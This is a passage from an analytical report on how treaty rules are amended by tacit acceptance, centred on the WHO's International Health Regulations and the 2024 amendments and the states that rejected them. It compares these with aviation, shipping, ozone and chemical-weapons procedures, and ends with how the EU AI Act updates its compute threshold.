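Opponents stopped the Net-Zero Framework before adoption, but governments at WHO adopted a large package of amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) by consensus in June 2024. Eleven states then rejected the package, seven of them because their parliaments had not yet approved the new rules.

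### Articles 21 and 22 of the WHO Constitution

WHO's plenary body, the World Health Assembly, gives each member state one vote. Article 21 of the WHO Constitution lets the Assembly make binding regulations on five subjects:

- quarantine and other measures to stop disease spreading between countries
- names for diseases, causes of death and public health practices
- standards for diagnostic procedures used internationally
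- standards for the safety, purity and potency of medicines and similar products in international trade
- the advertising and labelling of those products

The Assembly has used this power for only two sets of rules, the IHR and regulations on classifying diseases and causes of death.

The Assembly adopts regulations by a simple majority of the members present and voting. Binding rules on other health matters require a treaty under Article 19, which the Assembly adopts by a two-thirds vote and each member then decides whether to accept. Governments used this slower process for the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, which covers matters such as technology transfer and supply chains for medical products.

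Under Article 22, a regulation enters into force for all members after due notice of its adoption, except for members that send WHO's Director-General a rejection or reservation within the period stated in the notice. Article 55 of the IHR applies the same procedure to amendments.

A WHO regulation binds every state that doesn't reject it, however many others do. If 100 of the IHR's 197 parties rejected an amendment, it would still bind the other 97. At ICAO and the IMO, by contrast, enough objecting states can block a rule for everyone.

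### How a state rejects an amendment or makes a reservation

Under Article 59 of the IHR, a state has ten months to reject an amendment or make a reservation, and a rejection or reservation received later has no effect. The amendment enters into force after twelve months. Both periods run from the date the Director-General notifies states of the adoption, which may be months after the vote.

Under Article 61, a rejected amendment does not enter into force for the state that rejected it. The state doesn't have to give reasons, and it can withdraw its rejection at any time by writing to the Director-General. If the twelve months are already over, the amendment binds the state as soon as the letter arrives.

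Reservations get more scrutiny. Article 62 forbids any that are incompatible with the object and purpose of the IHR, and it treats a rejection of part of an amendment as a reservation. The Director-General gives the other parties three months to object. The reservation stands unless at least a third of them, about 66 states, do so. In that case, the Director-General invites the reserving state to withdraw it within another three months. If the state refuses, the matter goes to the Health Assembly, which can decide by majority vote that the reservation is incompatible. The amendment then doesn't bind the state until it withdraws the reservation.

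At worst, therefore, none of the amendment applies to a state that makes a reservation. The state could have got the same result without any review by rejecting the whole amendment from the start. The procedure protects the common text from piecemeal acceptance, but it gives a government with one objection some reason to reject the whole package.

Two parties made reservations to the 2024 amendments. Switzerland accepted them except for a duty to address misinformation and disinformation, citing its constitutional guarantees of free expression. The Holy See, which isn't a WHO member, reserved its position on a new financing mechanism and on sending its disputes with WHO to the World Health Assembly.

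Under Article 59(3), a government that accepts an amendment but can't change its laws in time can declare which adjustments are outstanding and take up to twelve more months to make them.

### From quarantine rules to the 2005 regulations

Before 1951, a series of sanitary conventions governed quarantine, each binding only the states that had joined it. The Assembly replaced them that year with a single set of International Sanitary Regulations. It adopted additional regulations five times between 1955 and 1965, renamed the rules the International Health Regulations in 1969, and amended them in 1973 and 1981.

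When SARS, a new respiratory disease, spread between countries in 2003, the Regulations required states to report only outbreaks of cholera, plague and yellow fever. In response, governments completely revised the Regulations in 2005. States must now notify WHO of any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever its cause, and WHO's Director-General can declare such an emergency. States must also maintain core capacities, which are the staff, laboratories and plans needed to detect and respond to outbreaks.

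No state rejected the 2005 regulations, but India and the United States made reservations. India kept the right it had under the 1969 rules to treat a whole country as infected once that country had reported yellow fever.

In its reservation, the United States said it would carry out its obligations in a way consistent with the federal division of powers in its constitution. Where a duty to build core capacities fell to the individual states, the federal government would only bring it to their attention "with a favorable recommendation". Iran objected that this let parts of the United States exempt themselves. The EU's members declared that, as they understood the reservation, the United States was not questioning the obligations themselves. One objection was far short of a third of the parties, so the reservation stood.

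Between 2005 and the COVID-19 pandemic, the regulations were amended only once, in 2014, when a technical change made yellow fever vaccination certificates valid for life. Member states and WHO staff were reluctant to reopen the text because they could not predict how a negotiation would end. Article 22 makes it easy to bring an amendment into force, but governments must first be willing to negotiate one.

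### The 2022 amendments and the new deadlines

In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of amendments to correct weaknesses the pandemic had exposed. That May, the Assembly could agree only on changes to the timetable for future amendments. The period before entry into force fell from 24 months to 12, and the period for rejections and reservations from 18 months to 10.

The old timetable still applied to this change. The Director-General gave notice of it on 31 May 2022, states had until 1 December 2023 to reject it, and it entered into force on 31 May 2024.

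Four states refused. Iran gave no reason. The Netherlands wrote that it could not meet its constitutional requirements before the deadline, and New Zealand wrote that it needed more time to consider the amendments. Slovakia's newly formed government objected to the shorter periods themselves. It pointed out that states were negotiating many other changes to the IHR, some of which it thought would conflict with Slovakia's constitution, and it did not want less time to examine them.

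The four states that refused keep the old periods for every later amendment until they withdraw their refusals, so WHO has to run two timetables for each change to the IHR.

### The 2024 amendments

After the 2022 session, governments submitted more than 300 proposals. They adopted a much smaller set on 1 June 2024, one day after the new timetable took effect. WHO then had to align the text in its six official languages, so the Director-General did not give notice until 19 September 2024. That date set the deadline for rejections at 19 July 2025 and entry into force at 19 September 2025.

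The new timetable brought the amendments into force a year sooner than the old one would have. Even so, three years and eight months passed between the first US proposals and entry into force, and negotiation took up most of that time.

Many of the changes are administrative. Each state must name a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work on the regulations, and travellers' health documents may be digital. The amendments also create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

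The more political changes came mainly from developing countries, which had struggled to obtain vaccines during the pandemic. WHO must now help states get timely and fair access to medical products in an emergency. Governments must support that work, but only as far as their own laws and resources allow. A new mechanism will coordinate existing sources of money, although developing countries had wanted a dedicated fund. Experts who reviewed the original proposals had warned that some of WHO's new duties on medical products might exceed its constitutional mandate. Like the emissions price in MARPOL, these provisions tested whether a procedure designed for technical rules could also handle political ones, but governments weakened them enough to reach consensus.

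### Seven rejections for parliaments and four on political grounds

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus in 2024, but a year later eleven governments could not or would not accept them. WHO received one rejection in February 2025 and the other ten between 4 July and the deadline on 19 July.

The table's last column draws on two later counts. In *Update from the World Health Organization*, Shideed and Barragán Montes listed the parties bound by each version of the IHR in the first half of 2026. In July 2026, the European Commission listed the EU members that had rejected the amendments.

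| State | Letter received in 2025 | Reason in the letter | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 21 February | Parliamentary approval pending | Rejection stood in July 2026 |
| Israel | 4 July | "Continuation of the current circumstances" | Rejection stood in first half of 2026 |
| Canada | 8 July | Domestic treaty process unfinished | Rejection stood in first half of 2026 |
| Czech Republic | 14 July | Constitutional requirements not yet met | Rejection stood in July 2026 |
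| Germany | 14 July | Legislation still in progress | Withdrawn |
| Philippines | 15 July | Domestic legal requirements not yet met | Rejection stood in first half of 2026 |
| Austria | 17 July | Parliamentary approval pending | Rejection stood in July 2026 |
| United States | 17 July | None | Rejection stood in first half of 2026 |
| Argentina | 18 July | Review of legal, institutional and budgetary effects | Rejection stood in first half of 2026 |
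| Italy | 18 July | None | Rejection stood in July 2026 |
| Brazil | 19 July | Approval by Congress required | Rejection stood in first half of 2026 |

Seven states rejected the amendments to gain time: Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines. Their constitutions or treaty procedures did not let their governments accept new international obligations by staying silent. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* explains that Germany's constitution required ratifying legislation, which also needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the federal states. The Philippines welcomed the amendments in the same letter that rejected them, and Brazil said it had already begun preparing to apply the parts its executive branch controlled.

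Germany is the only one of the eleven known to have withdrawn its rejection, and neither count includes it among the states not bound by the 2024 amendments.

The Netherlands rejected both the 2022 and the 2024 amendments, so it remains bound by the 2005 regulations with only the 2014 amendment. Because it had rejected the 2022 changes, it still had 18 months to respond to the 2024 ones, until 19 March 2026, and they would not have bound it before 19 September 2026. It sent its rejection more than a year before the deadline because it already knew that its parliamentary procedure would not finish in time.

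Slovakia had the same longer deadline and has also rejected both sets, according to the European Commission. That makes at least twelve rejections of the 2024 amendments, eleven of which arrived by July 2025. For Iran and New Zealand, the amendments were due to take effect in September 2026 unless those states rejected them by March.

The other four rejections, from Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, appear to have been political. The United States explained its position most fully. The US health department's release *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claims that the amendments would give WHO "the ability to order global lockdowns, travel restrictions" and other measures. The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics* reports that the administration saw the amendments as violating American sovereignty.

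The text does not support the claim about lockdowns. The IHR define WHO's emergency recommendations as non-binding advice, and the 2024 amendments did not change that. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argues that the amendments give WHO no new powers and describes WHO as a facilitator in the supply of medical products. A narrower objection would have been easier to defend, for example one to the requirement that states be able to address misinformation. Switzerland dealt with that requirement through a reservation.

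The US rejection also reversed the country's earlier policy. The United States had started the amendment process in 2022 and had proposed the shorter deadline for rejection. After the presidency changed hands, it rejected the amendments in July 2025, two days before that deadline. A long gap between adoption and the rejection deadline gives parliaments more time, but it also gives a new government more opportunity to undo what its predecessor negotiated.

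Israel's motive is less clear. Its letter does not criticise the amendments and keeps open the possibility of withdrawing the rejection later, with or without reservations.

### The United States and Argentina after leaving WHO

The United States left WHO in January 2026, a year after giving notice, and Argentina has left too. It is unsettled whether leaving WHO also ends a state's obligations under the IHR.

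The regulations have no provision for a member that leaves WHO. Under Article 64, a state outside WHO can become a party by accepting the regulations and can later withdraw on six months' notice. The article was written for states such as the Holy See, which became a party without joining WHO, and it is unclear whether it also covers a state that became a party as a member and later left.

A state that leaves WHO may still be bound by the IHR, because they do not make membership a condition of remaining a party. The US government seemed to share this view in 2025, when HHS warned that the amendments would become binding unless rejected in time, "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO". But Article 22 makes regulations binding on "Members", so a state that leaves may no longer be bound.

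WHO takes the first view in its own count. Shideed and Barragán Montes include both countries among the 197 parties and list them under the version of the Regulations with the 2014 and 2022 amendments. On that view, both countries must still report potential emergencies to WHO, and the US reservation on federalism still applies.

### What a "pandemic emergency" means for a state that rejected the term

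The rejections have left three main versions of the IHR in use. In the first half of 2026, the text with both sets of amendments applied to 184 parties. Nine had the 2022 changes but not those of 2024, and four had neither. If Iran and New Zealand did not reject the 2024 amendments, a fourth version took effect for them in September 2026, with the new rules on health emergencies but the old deadlines for amendments.

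The new level of alert, the pandemic emergency, shows how much these differences matter. It is an international emergency caused by a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so. The disease must also be overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting societies or economies, or be likely to, and it must require closely coordinated international action.

Germany has accepted the term "pandemic emergency", while Canada, if its rejection still stands, has not. But every pandemic emergency is by definition also a public health emergency of international concern, a category Canada accepted in 2005. If the Director-General declared a pandemic emergency over a new strain of influenza, Canada would therefore still receive WHO's recommendations and have to tell WHO if it went beyond them by closing its borders.

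Canada would not have the new duties to support WHO's work on access to medical products or to work with other states on financing, but those duties do not depend on the higher alert. The provisions on medical products apply in any public health emergency of international concern, so Germany would have been bound by them even if the Director-General had declared only the lower level of alert. The term itself therefore changes little about the legal position of a state that rejected it.

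On 17 May 2026 the Director-General determined that an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was a public health emergency of international concern but did not meet the criteria for the new category, a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026). In remarks to reporters published by WHO (2026), he said this was the first time a Director-General had made such a decision before convening the expert committee that normally advises on it. The committee met two days after the determination and agreed. Because the declaration used the older category, it had the same meaning for all 197 parties.

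A pandemic emergency would matter more under the Pandemic Agreement, which uses the same definition and relies on the Director-General's decision under the IHR. A state could reject the term in one instrument and accept it in the other.

The split also complicates running the regulations. Most parties had until 8 November 2025 to object to the Swiss and Holy See reservations, but states that had rejected the 2022 amendments had until 8 February 2026. The 2024 amendments created a committee of "all States Parties" to oversee implementation, without specifying whether that includes states that rejected the article establishing it. The committee's first meeting was scheduled for 31 August to 2 September 2026. Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, note that under the draft rules its technical subcommittee could include experts from states not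 bound by the 2024 amendments.

### Did the shorter deadline cause more rejections?

Seven governments said they had run out of time, so the cut in the deadline from 18 months to 10 might seem to explain the rejections. The record since 2005 appears at first to support this.

| Change to the IHR | Main subject | Time to reject | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Complete revision | 18 months | 0 |
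| 2014 | Yellow fever certificates | 18 months | 0 |
| 2022 | Deadlines for later amendments | 18 months | 4 |
| 2024 | Alerts, medical products, financing and institutions | 10 months for most states | At least 12 |

But states had already begun rejecting amendments under the longer, 18-month period. The 2022 amendments changed only five articles, all procedural, yet the Netherlands and New Zealand needed more time.

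The individual cases from 2025 also weaken the explanation. A longer deadline would probably not have changed the four political decisions, and the Netherlands rejected the amendments despite having 18 months. Austria and the Czech Republic had ten months, but their rejections were still in place in July 2026, four months after an 18-month period would have ended. That leaves Brazil, Canada, Germany and the Philippines, so the shorter deadline accounts for at most four of the eleven rejections, unless Austria and the Czech Republic would have moved faster with a deadline still ahead of them. Once they had rejected the amendments, they had no further date to meet.

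Germany's rejection is the one that a longer deadline would most likely have prevented, since Germany completed its procedure and withdrew the rejection within about a year.

Some of the delay arose inside the EU. The EU can't join the IHR, but it has common rules on some of the matters the amendments cover. Its governments did not agree a joint decision inviting members to accept the amendments until 26 May 2025, less than eight weeks before the deadline. Five EU members rejected them anyway. In its letter to WHO, Hungary cited the late decision as a reason it could not finish its own legislation by September.

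Hungary, however, did not reject the amendments. It joined Croatia, Cyprus, France, Ireland, Latvia, Malta and South Africa in asking for the extra year that Article 59(3) allows for changing national law. Because the amendment binds the state during that year, the extension helps only governments that can accept a rule before parliament passes the necessary legislation, not those whose constitutions require parliament to approve the obligation first. Governments facing the same deadline used different options, so national constitutions explain the pattern of rejections better than the length of the deadline does.

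A short deadline can also lead to acceptance without scrutiny, which a count of rejections does not measure. Australia did not reject the amendments, so they bound it from September 2025. Its parliamentary committee on treaties had begun considering them, but the inquiry lapsed when Parliament ended its session before an election. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the committee received them again on 29 July 2025, ten days after the deadline for rejection, and held its public hearing on 23 October, a month after they entered into force. By then, four organised campaigns had produced more than 14,000 submissions.

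The shorter timetable brought the rules into force a year earlier for most parties. It also led to perhaps four additional rejections, all from governments that said they were working towards acceptance, and gave parliaments elsewhere less time to object before the rules became binding.

### Compliance during COVID-19

When COVID-19 appeared, the IHR bound 196 states, and none had rejected them. Many still failed to do what they required.

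Article 43 of the International Health Regulations allows a state to take stricter health measures than WHO recommends if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would work. If the measure significantly interferes with international traffic, for example by refusing entry to travellers, the state must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain the health reasons. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and did not recommend travel restrictions. By 7 February it had identified 72 states that had imposed them, but only 23 had sent it an official report.

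People can disagree about whether a particular border closure was justified, especially in the first weeks of a pandemic caused by an unknown virus. The duty to report a closure is much simpler, and about two thirds of those governments had not met it.

The restrictions also weakened the incentive to report outbreaks. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told WHO about a new variant of the virus, later named Omicron. Within days many governments had suspended flights from southern Africa, although WHO advised against blanket bans. In aviation and shipping, losing access to foreign airports and seaports is usually a penalty for falling below the common standard, but South Africa lost access after reporting the variant as the IHR required.

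Other states had accepted the 2005 regulations by staying silent but lacked the laboratories or trained staff to comply. The regulations gave them five years to build their core capacities, with a possible extension of two more. In 2015 the Assembly extended the deadline again because several states had still not met it, mainly for lack of money.

WHO has few ways to respond when a state does not comply. It can ask a government to reconsider a travel restriction but cannot order the restriction lifted. Two states can take a dispute to arbitration only if both have agreed to it.

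The 2024 amendments left most of this unchanged. Several governments had proposed tighter limits on travel restrictions, but the only related change adopted lets the Director-General help the states concerned consult each other. The United States and the EU had wanted a stronger mechanism for checking compliance. The new implementation committee is instead limited to advice and cooperation, and the amended text describes it as "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive".

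## What the three bodies have in common and where they differ

The table compares the ICAO, IMO and WHO procedures on the five choices any amendment procedure involves, and shows how long each body's procedure takes.

| | ICAO annexes | SOLAS technical chapters | MARPOL annexes | IHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts | Two thirds of the 36-member Council | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Two thirds of parties present and voting | Simple majority of WHO members present and voting |
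| Time to object | About 4 months | 2 years, or another period of at least 1 year | At least 10 months | 10 months from notice |
| What silence means | The standard takes effect, and the state should comply or report a difference | The state is bound | The state is bound, unless it requires its own express approval | The state is bound |
| Collective block | Majority of all members | More than one third of parties, or half of world tonnage | At least one third of parties, or half of world tonnage | None |
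| What one state alone may do | File a difference from all or part of a standard | Object, or take an extra year | Object, or withhold express approval | Reject the whole, reserve against part, or take extra time to change its laws |
| Shortest time from adoption to legal effect | About 4 months | 18 months | 16 months | 12 months, plus the time taken to send notice |

An outvoted government can join others to stop a rule for everyone, or it can opt out alone. A body that makes one of these hard tends to make the other easy. ICAO's members need 97 disapprovals to stop a standard, but any of them can file a difference without permission. WHO's members can't stop an amendment once the Assembly has adopted it, but each can reject it by letter. At IMO, a few large ship registries can defeat an amendment, but a state that objects alone gains little because foreign ports can still hold its ships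 to the new rule.

Shipping and health both use a threshold of one third, but for opposite purposes. A third of MARPOL's parties can stop an amendment that the rest want, which protects governments from a new text. Under the IHR, a third of the parties can challenge a single state's reservation, which makes it harder for governments to accept only the parts they like.

ICAO's opt-out is the most permissive. A state can depart from a single sentence of a standard, and it can give notice after the standard has taken effect. Under the two IMO conventions and the IHR, a government that misses the deadline for opting out is bound. The advantage of this stricter rule over ICAO's is that everyone knows which states are bound once the deadline has passed.

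Whether a government can opt out late also helps explain the waiting times. ICAO can allow four months because a government that misses the date can still file a difference. SOLAS allows at least a year, and a government that misses that deadline cannot object later. The IHR now have a fairly short deadline and no late opt-out, which is the hardest combination for a slow parliament.

### Why the default matters

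All four procedures rest on the assumption that many governments will do nothing, so the result depends on the legal effect of inaction under the treaty. In *Treaty Options*, Galbraith (2013) tested how much this matters by comparing the legal devices that let a state vary its commitment to a treaty, such as reservations, opt-in clauses and opt-out clauses.

Much of Galbraith's evidence concerns the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Many treaties let states choose whether the court may decide disputes about them, but they present the choice in different ways. Galbraith used a database of treaties to compare how often states accepted the court's jurisdiction under each presentation. The table gives her averages as reported by van Aaken (2014) in *Behavioral International Law and Economics*.

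| How the treaty presents the choice | Result if a state does nothing | States accepting jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| The court has jurisdiction, and a state may make a reservation although the clause does not mention one | Jurisdiction | 95% |
| The court has jurisdiction, and the clause expressly lets a state opt out | Jurisdiction | 80% |
| The court has jurisdiction only over states that opt in | No jurisdiction | 5% |

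The UN climate convention lets parties opt in to the court's jurisdiction. Only the Netherlands had done so, according to Hyvarinen's *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*.

If similar states faced the second and third versions, about 5 percent would accept the court under either, about 20 percent would refuse it under either, and the remaining 75 percent would follow the treaty's default. A state's silence has the same effect in the first two rows, but mentioning the right to opt out was associated with four times as many states using it.

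Galbraith's explanation is that people tend to stay with a default and notice some options more than others. Her comparison of human rights treaties supports this. Some offer an extra commitment, such as a complaints procedure, through an opt-in clause in the main text, and others put it in a separate optional protocol. The legal consequences are the same, but states joined the protocols at much higher rates. Galbraith suggests that officials either have these biases themselves or expect the public at home to have them.

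Van Aaken acknowledges that applying findings about individuals to governments is risky, and writes in a shorter essay with the same title that "States cannot be put into the lab." Several ministries may review a treaty, and groups can correct their members' errors or make them worse. Experienced negotiators also handle complex information better than the students who take part in most experiments.

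A less psychological explanation is that accepting an extra commitment takes work. An official may have to consult other ministries, draft a legal opinion and find time in parliament, all for a court case that may never happen. But this workload explains opt-out clauses less well, because a government joining a treaty is already sending a formal document and can add a sentence refusing the court. Four fifths of states did not add one. Some may have feared that refusing would look bad, and others probably didn't care enough to raise it.

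Part of the gap must also come from governments' real support for the court's jurisdiction. Negotiators choose the clause, and they are more likely to make jurisdiction the default when most governments already favour it. A government that strongly dislikes the court may also stay out of a treaty with an opt-out clause, so it isn't counted among the parties. The difference between 80 and 5 percent is therefore larger than the effect that changing the default would have on a given group of states.

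SOLAS provides a better test of inertia, because the subject and many of the governments stayed the same when the default changed. Seven sets of amendments failed when silence counted as rejection, and dozens took effect once it counted as acceptance. This suggests that most of the governments that stayed silent in the 1960s did not mind the rules but had not got round to accepting them.

Many states joined CORSIA even though its voluntary phases required them to opt in. By 2026, 130 had done so, about two thirds of ICAO's members, compared with 5 percent for the ICJ. Governments had more reason to pay attention to CORSIA, since the choice affected their airlines and the offsetting scheme as a whole. Defaults seem to matter most when a government is nearly indifferent. They would matter less for a rule that threatens a major industry, because its opponents will keep track of the deadline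 for objecting.

### Can silence count as consent?

If many governments follow the default out of indifference or lack of time, it is doubtful whether they have agreed to anything. Lawyers and political theorists disagree about how much this matters.

Guzman (2012) argues in *Against Consent* that international lawyers value consent too highly. When every affected state must agree, only changes that benefit all of them can pass, so a rule that would help most states and slightly harm one may fail. A state can also hold out for concessions, and negotiators may weaken a text until nobody objects. Guzman calls the result a status quo bias.

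Guzman argues that a rule can be worth having even if many break it, in response to the usual objection that states won't obey rules they have not accepted. War crimes occur in most wars, but the prohibition is worthwhile if it prevents some of them. Consent also doesn't guarantee compliance. Developing countries agreed to the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property because membership required it, but most would have preferred not to have those rules, and compliance has been a major problem.

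In *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, Helfer (2008) distinguishes a participation deficit, when too few states are bound by a rule, from a compliance deficit, when states that are bound break it. Binding unwilling states reduces the participation deficit but may increase the compliance deficit. From cases in counter-terrorism, environmental protection and human rights, Helfer concludes that lawmaking without consent can reduce both when the problem and the institutions around it make compliance each state's best choice.

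Many aviation and shipping safety rules fit Helfer's favourable case, because an airline or shipowner that ignores them risks losing access to foreign airports or seaports. Travel restrictions during COVID-19 fit the unfavourable case, because governments saw little to gain from reporting them, even though they had accepted the duty to do so.

Opt-out procedures are milder than the lawmaking Guzman and Helfer discuss, since a state that objects in time can usually escape the rule. They address the holdout problem by letting other states go ahead, but they don't address free riding, where a state stays out and still benefits from what the others do. Guzman recommends wider use of soft law, meaning norms that influence states without formally binding them, especially those produced by international organisations and tribunals.

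Krisch (2013) argues in *From Consent to Consultation*, an early version of the article published as *The Decay of Consent*, that the case against consent is one-sided and leaves out arguments about which decisions belong at the international level. But Krisch also finds that governments are already working around consent. Krisch's examples, according to Pavel (2025) in *The ethics of state consent to international law*, include soft law, states acting alone, and countries applying their own competition law beyond their borders. Such methods often lack legitimacy. In their comment on *The Decay of Consent*, Benvenisti and Downs discuss the concern that the move to informal institutions leads towards more hierarchical government.

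This strengthens the case for tacit acceptance, because the alternative to a common rule may be a rule set by one powerful state or bloc. The EU's plan to charge for emissions on more international flights would affect foreign airlines whether or not their governments agreed. At ICAO or IMO, those governments can at least formally oppose a common rule.

Critics reply that a right to object is little use to a ministry that hasn't read the text. A similar problem affects reservations to treaties, where silence also counts as acceptance. Van Aaken notes that many governments, especially in small and poor countries, may be unable to monitor every reservation, and that others may put off doing so.

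Defenders have a good legal argument that the government accepted this meaning of silence when it joined the treaty, but Guzman's trade example shows the argument's limits. A country may join the IMO conventions because its ships need access to ports, whatever it thinks of the amendment procedure. If a government can sign a treaty reluctantly, its silence for a year is even weaker evidence of what it wants.

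Their better answer is that explicit acceptance also interprets silence, by treating it as refusal. Under either rule, an overstretched ministry's silence doesn't show what it thinks, so the drafters have to decide which mistake does more harm. Delaying a lifejacket standard that the ministry would have accepted is probably worse than adopting it without a reply, but with a new charge on the country's shipowners, it may be worse to bind the country before anyone there has considered the cost.

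The rejections of the 2024 health amendments partly support the critics. None of the states known to have rejected them is a low-income country. The Netherlands and Germany had officials who could see that parliament would miss the deadline and send a letter in time, and poorer countries may have stayed silent because they could not do the same. But their silence may also have been real agreement, since developing countries had asked for the provisions on medical products.

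Supporters of consent also see it as protection against stronger states. Samantha Besson, a legal scholar whom Pavel quotes, argues that it lets small and weak states resist domination by large ones and gives all states an equal voice. In the introduction to a volume on consent, Besson notes that domestic law no longer treats it as the basis of a law's validity. Opponents of consent ask why states should be different from citizens, who can't opt out of a traffic law by writing to the government.

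Pavel replies to Besson that unlimited consent leaves sovereignty insecure. She borrows Immanuel Kant's argument that people living without a state cannot have secure rights, because each person interprets their own rights, nobody has authority to impose an interpretation, and nobody can be sure that others will show restraint. Rights become secure only under common rules. Pavel argues that states are in a similar position, because one state's freedom is worth little if every other state is free to disregard it. She adds that powerful states already use consent selectively. For example, the permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves and their allies.

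Pavel's argument works best for basic rules that no state could be independent without, such as respect for borders. It doesn't show that a state must accept a particular fuel standard. Besson has the stronger position on technical rules, provided that small states can use their right to object in practice. Longer notice helps them do so, as does advice from a regional organisation on what an amendment would require.

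A government that has opted out may also stay out through inertia. To counter this, van Aaken mentions making opt-outs expire unless the state renews them. If rejections of the IHR amendments lapsed after two years, for example, Austria and the Czech Republic would have a new deadline for their domestic procedures. But renewal would create more work for small ministries, and a government with a constitutional objection might be bound because an official forgot to renew the opt-out.

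### Procedures with no individual opt-out

Two other treaties bind all their parties to the same technical rules by removing the individual opt-out. They protect reluctant governments at an earlier stage.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 2(9), its parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already controls, which the protocol calls an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a vote of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The adjustment normally enters into force six months after the parties receive formal notice of it, and it binds every party that has accepted controls on the chemical. A government can't object or make a reservation. It can withdraw from the protocol, but withdrawal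 takes a year, so the adjustment would normally bind it for some months first.

In September 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, used mainly in refrigeration and insulating foam, by ten years. The change took effect in May 2008. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties had to use this slower route in 2016 for HFCs, the replacements for HCFCs that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments were therefore willing to give up their opt-out on how quickly to phase out a chemical, but not on whether to control it. A fund that paid developing countries' costs and the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it also helped.

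The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses silence differently. Its Annex on Chemicals lists substances that states must declare, limit or open to inspection. Under Article XV, the convention's 41-member Executive Council examines a proposed change to the list and recommends whether to adopt it. If the council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change binds all parties, normally after 180 days.

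The objection therefore gives the objector a full debate and, if necessary, a vote, but it does not veto the change or exempt the objector from it. Uncontested changes go through without a meeting, and a small ministry that misses the deadline has some protection because any other party can object.

States first changed the list in 2019, the year after the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these nerve agents to Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled category. The Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019, but Russia objected and proposed its own list. The conference adopted both the joint proposal and a revised version of the Russian one by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

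Without the objection, the first proposal could have taken effect around October 2019, so the fuller procedure took about eight months longer. It also strengthened Russia's position in bargaining for its own additions. But it left all parties with the same list, including a government that had opposed the original proposal. Allowing ICAO-style differences would have been far worse here, because a state could have exempted itself from controls on a chemical weapon by announcing that it did not apply them.

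### When the procedure has worked

Tacit acceptance has worked best for rules with narrow technical content, where states wanted uniformity and staying out put them at a disadvantage. Some cases fit these three conditions poorly, and they show which conditions matter most.

The security code for ships and ports covered an entire industry, but it took effect only 19 months after adoption. The 2022 amendments to the IHR were much narrower, and four states still rejected them. Narrow content helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceptance. Agreement on the purpose and on who should pay seems to matter more. Governments largely agreed on the need for better security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the Net-Zero Framework divided them over the size of a charge and how to use the money.

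A shared interest in uniformity also matters less than it seems. The 2026 Ebola emergency showed that the IHR remain usable with several versions in force at once. Versions can coexist when the new parts add duties without changing the common core. Separate versions of a list of banned weapons would be harder to manage, because one state's exemption weakens everyone's security. Even a strong interest in uniformity is not enough to get a contested rule adopted. Container lines wanted one predictable set of emissions rules for shipping, but governments still postponed the vote.

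The penalty for staying out has the clearest effect, but mainly on whether states comply. WHO can't close ports or airports to a state that rejects its amendments, yet the 2024 package bound 184 parties, so states didn't need a threat to stay silent. They also have little to fear from breaking WHO's rules, as the unreported travel restrictions of 2020 showed. Thailand, by contrast, replaced its aviation regulator after a bad audit put its airlines' access to foreign markets at risk.

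The risk of losing access encourages states to follow a common rule only while the states that control access support that rule. The United States, one of those states, did not support the Net-Zero Framework.

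## How existing AI laws and proposed AI treaties would update their own rules

The EU can change the compute threshold in its AI Act if its lawmakers do not object. The first international treaty on AI can be amended only if every party accepts the change. Several proposed treaties would let a small council, or a single official, change limits that bind every member.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies directly in all 27 EU member states. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it identifies mainly by a threshold of 10^25 training operations. Article 51 requires the European Commission to change that threshold when technical progress, such as more efficient training methods, makes this necessary.

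The Commission does this through a delegated act, a device by which EU lawmakers let it amend limited parts of a law without passing a new one. Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new number and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where member governments vote. The number takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend the period by another three months, and the period ends early if both say they will not object.

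An objection takes a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which depends on both the number of countries and their populations. A government that dislikes the new threshold therefore has to win over most of the others. If it fails, the threshold applies in its country too, because EU members can't file a difference as ICAO members can.

This is a form of tacit acceptance, but the two institutions that can object, Parliament and the Council, have staff who follow the Commission's work. They are less likely than a small transport ministry to miss a deadline because nobody read the text. The Commission received its delegated power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke it earlier. A government that has joined SOLAS can object to an amendment, but it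 can't cancel the committee's power to adopt the next one.

Developers outside the EU have to follow the new threshold if they offer their models in the EU, although their governments have no vote on it.

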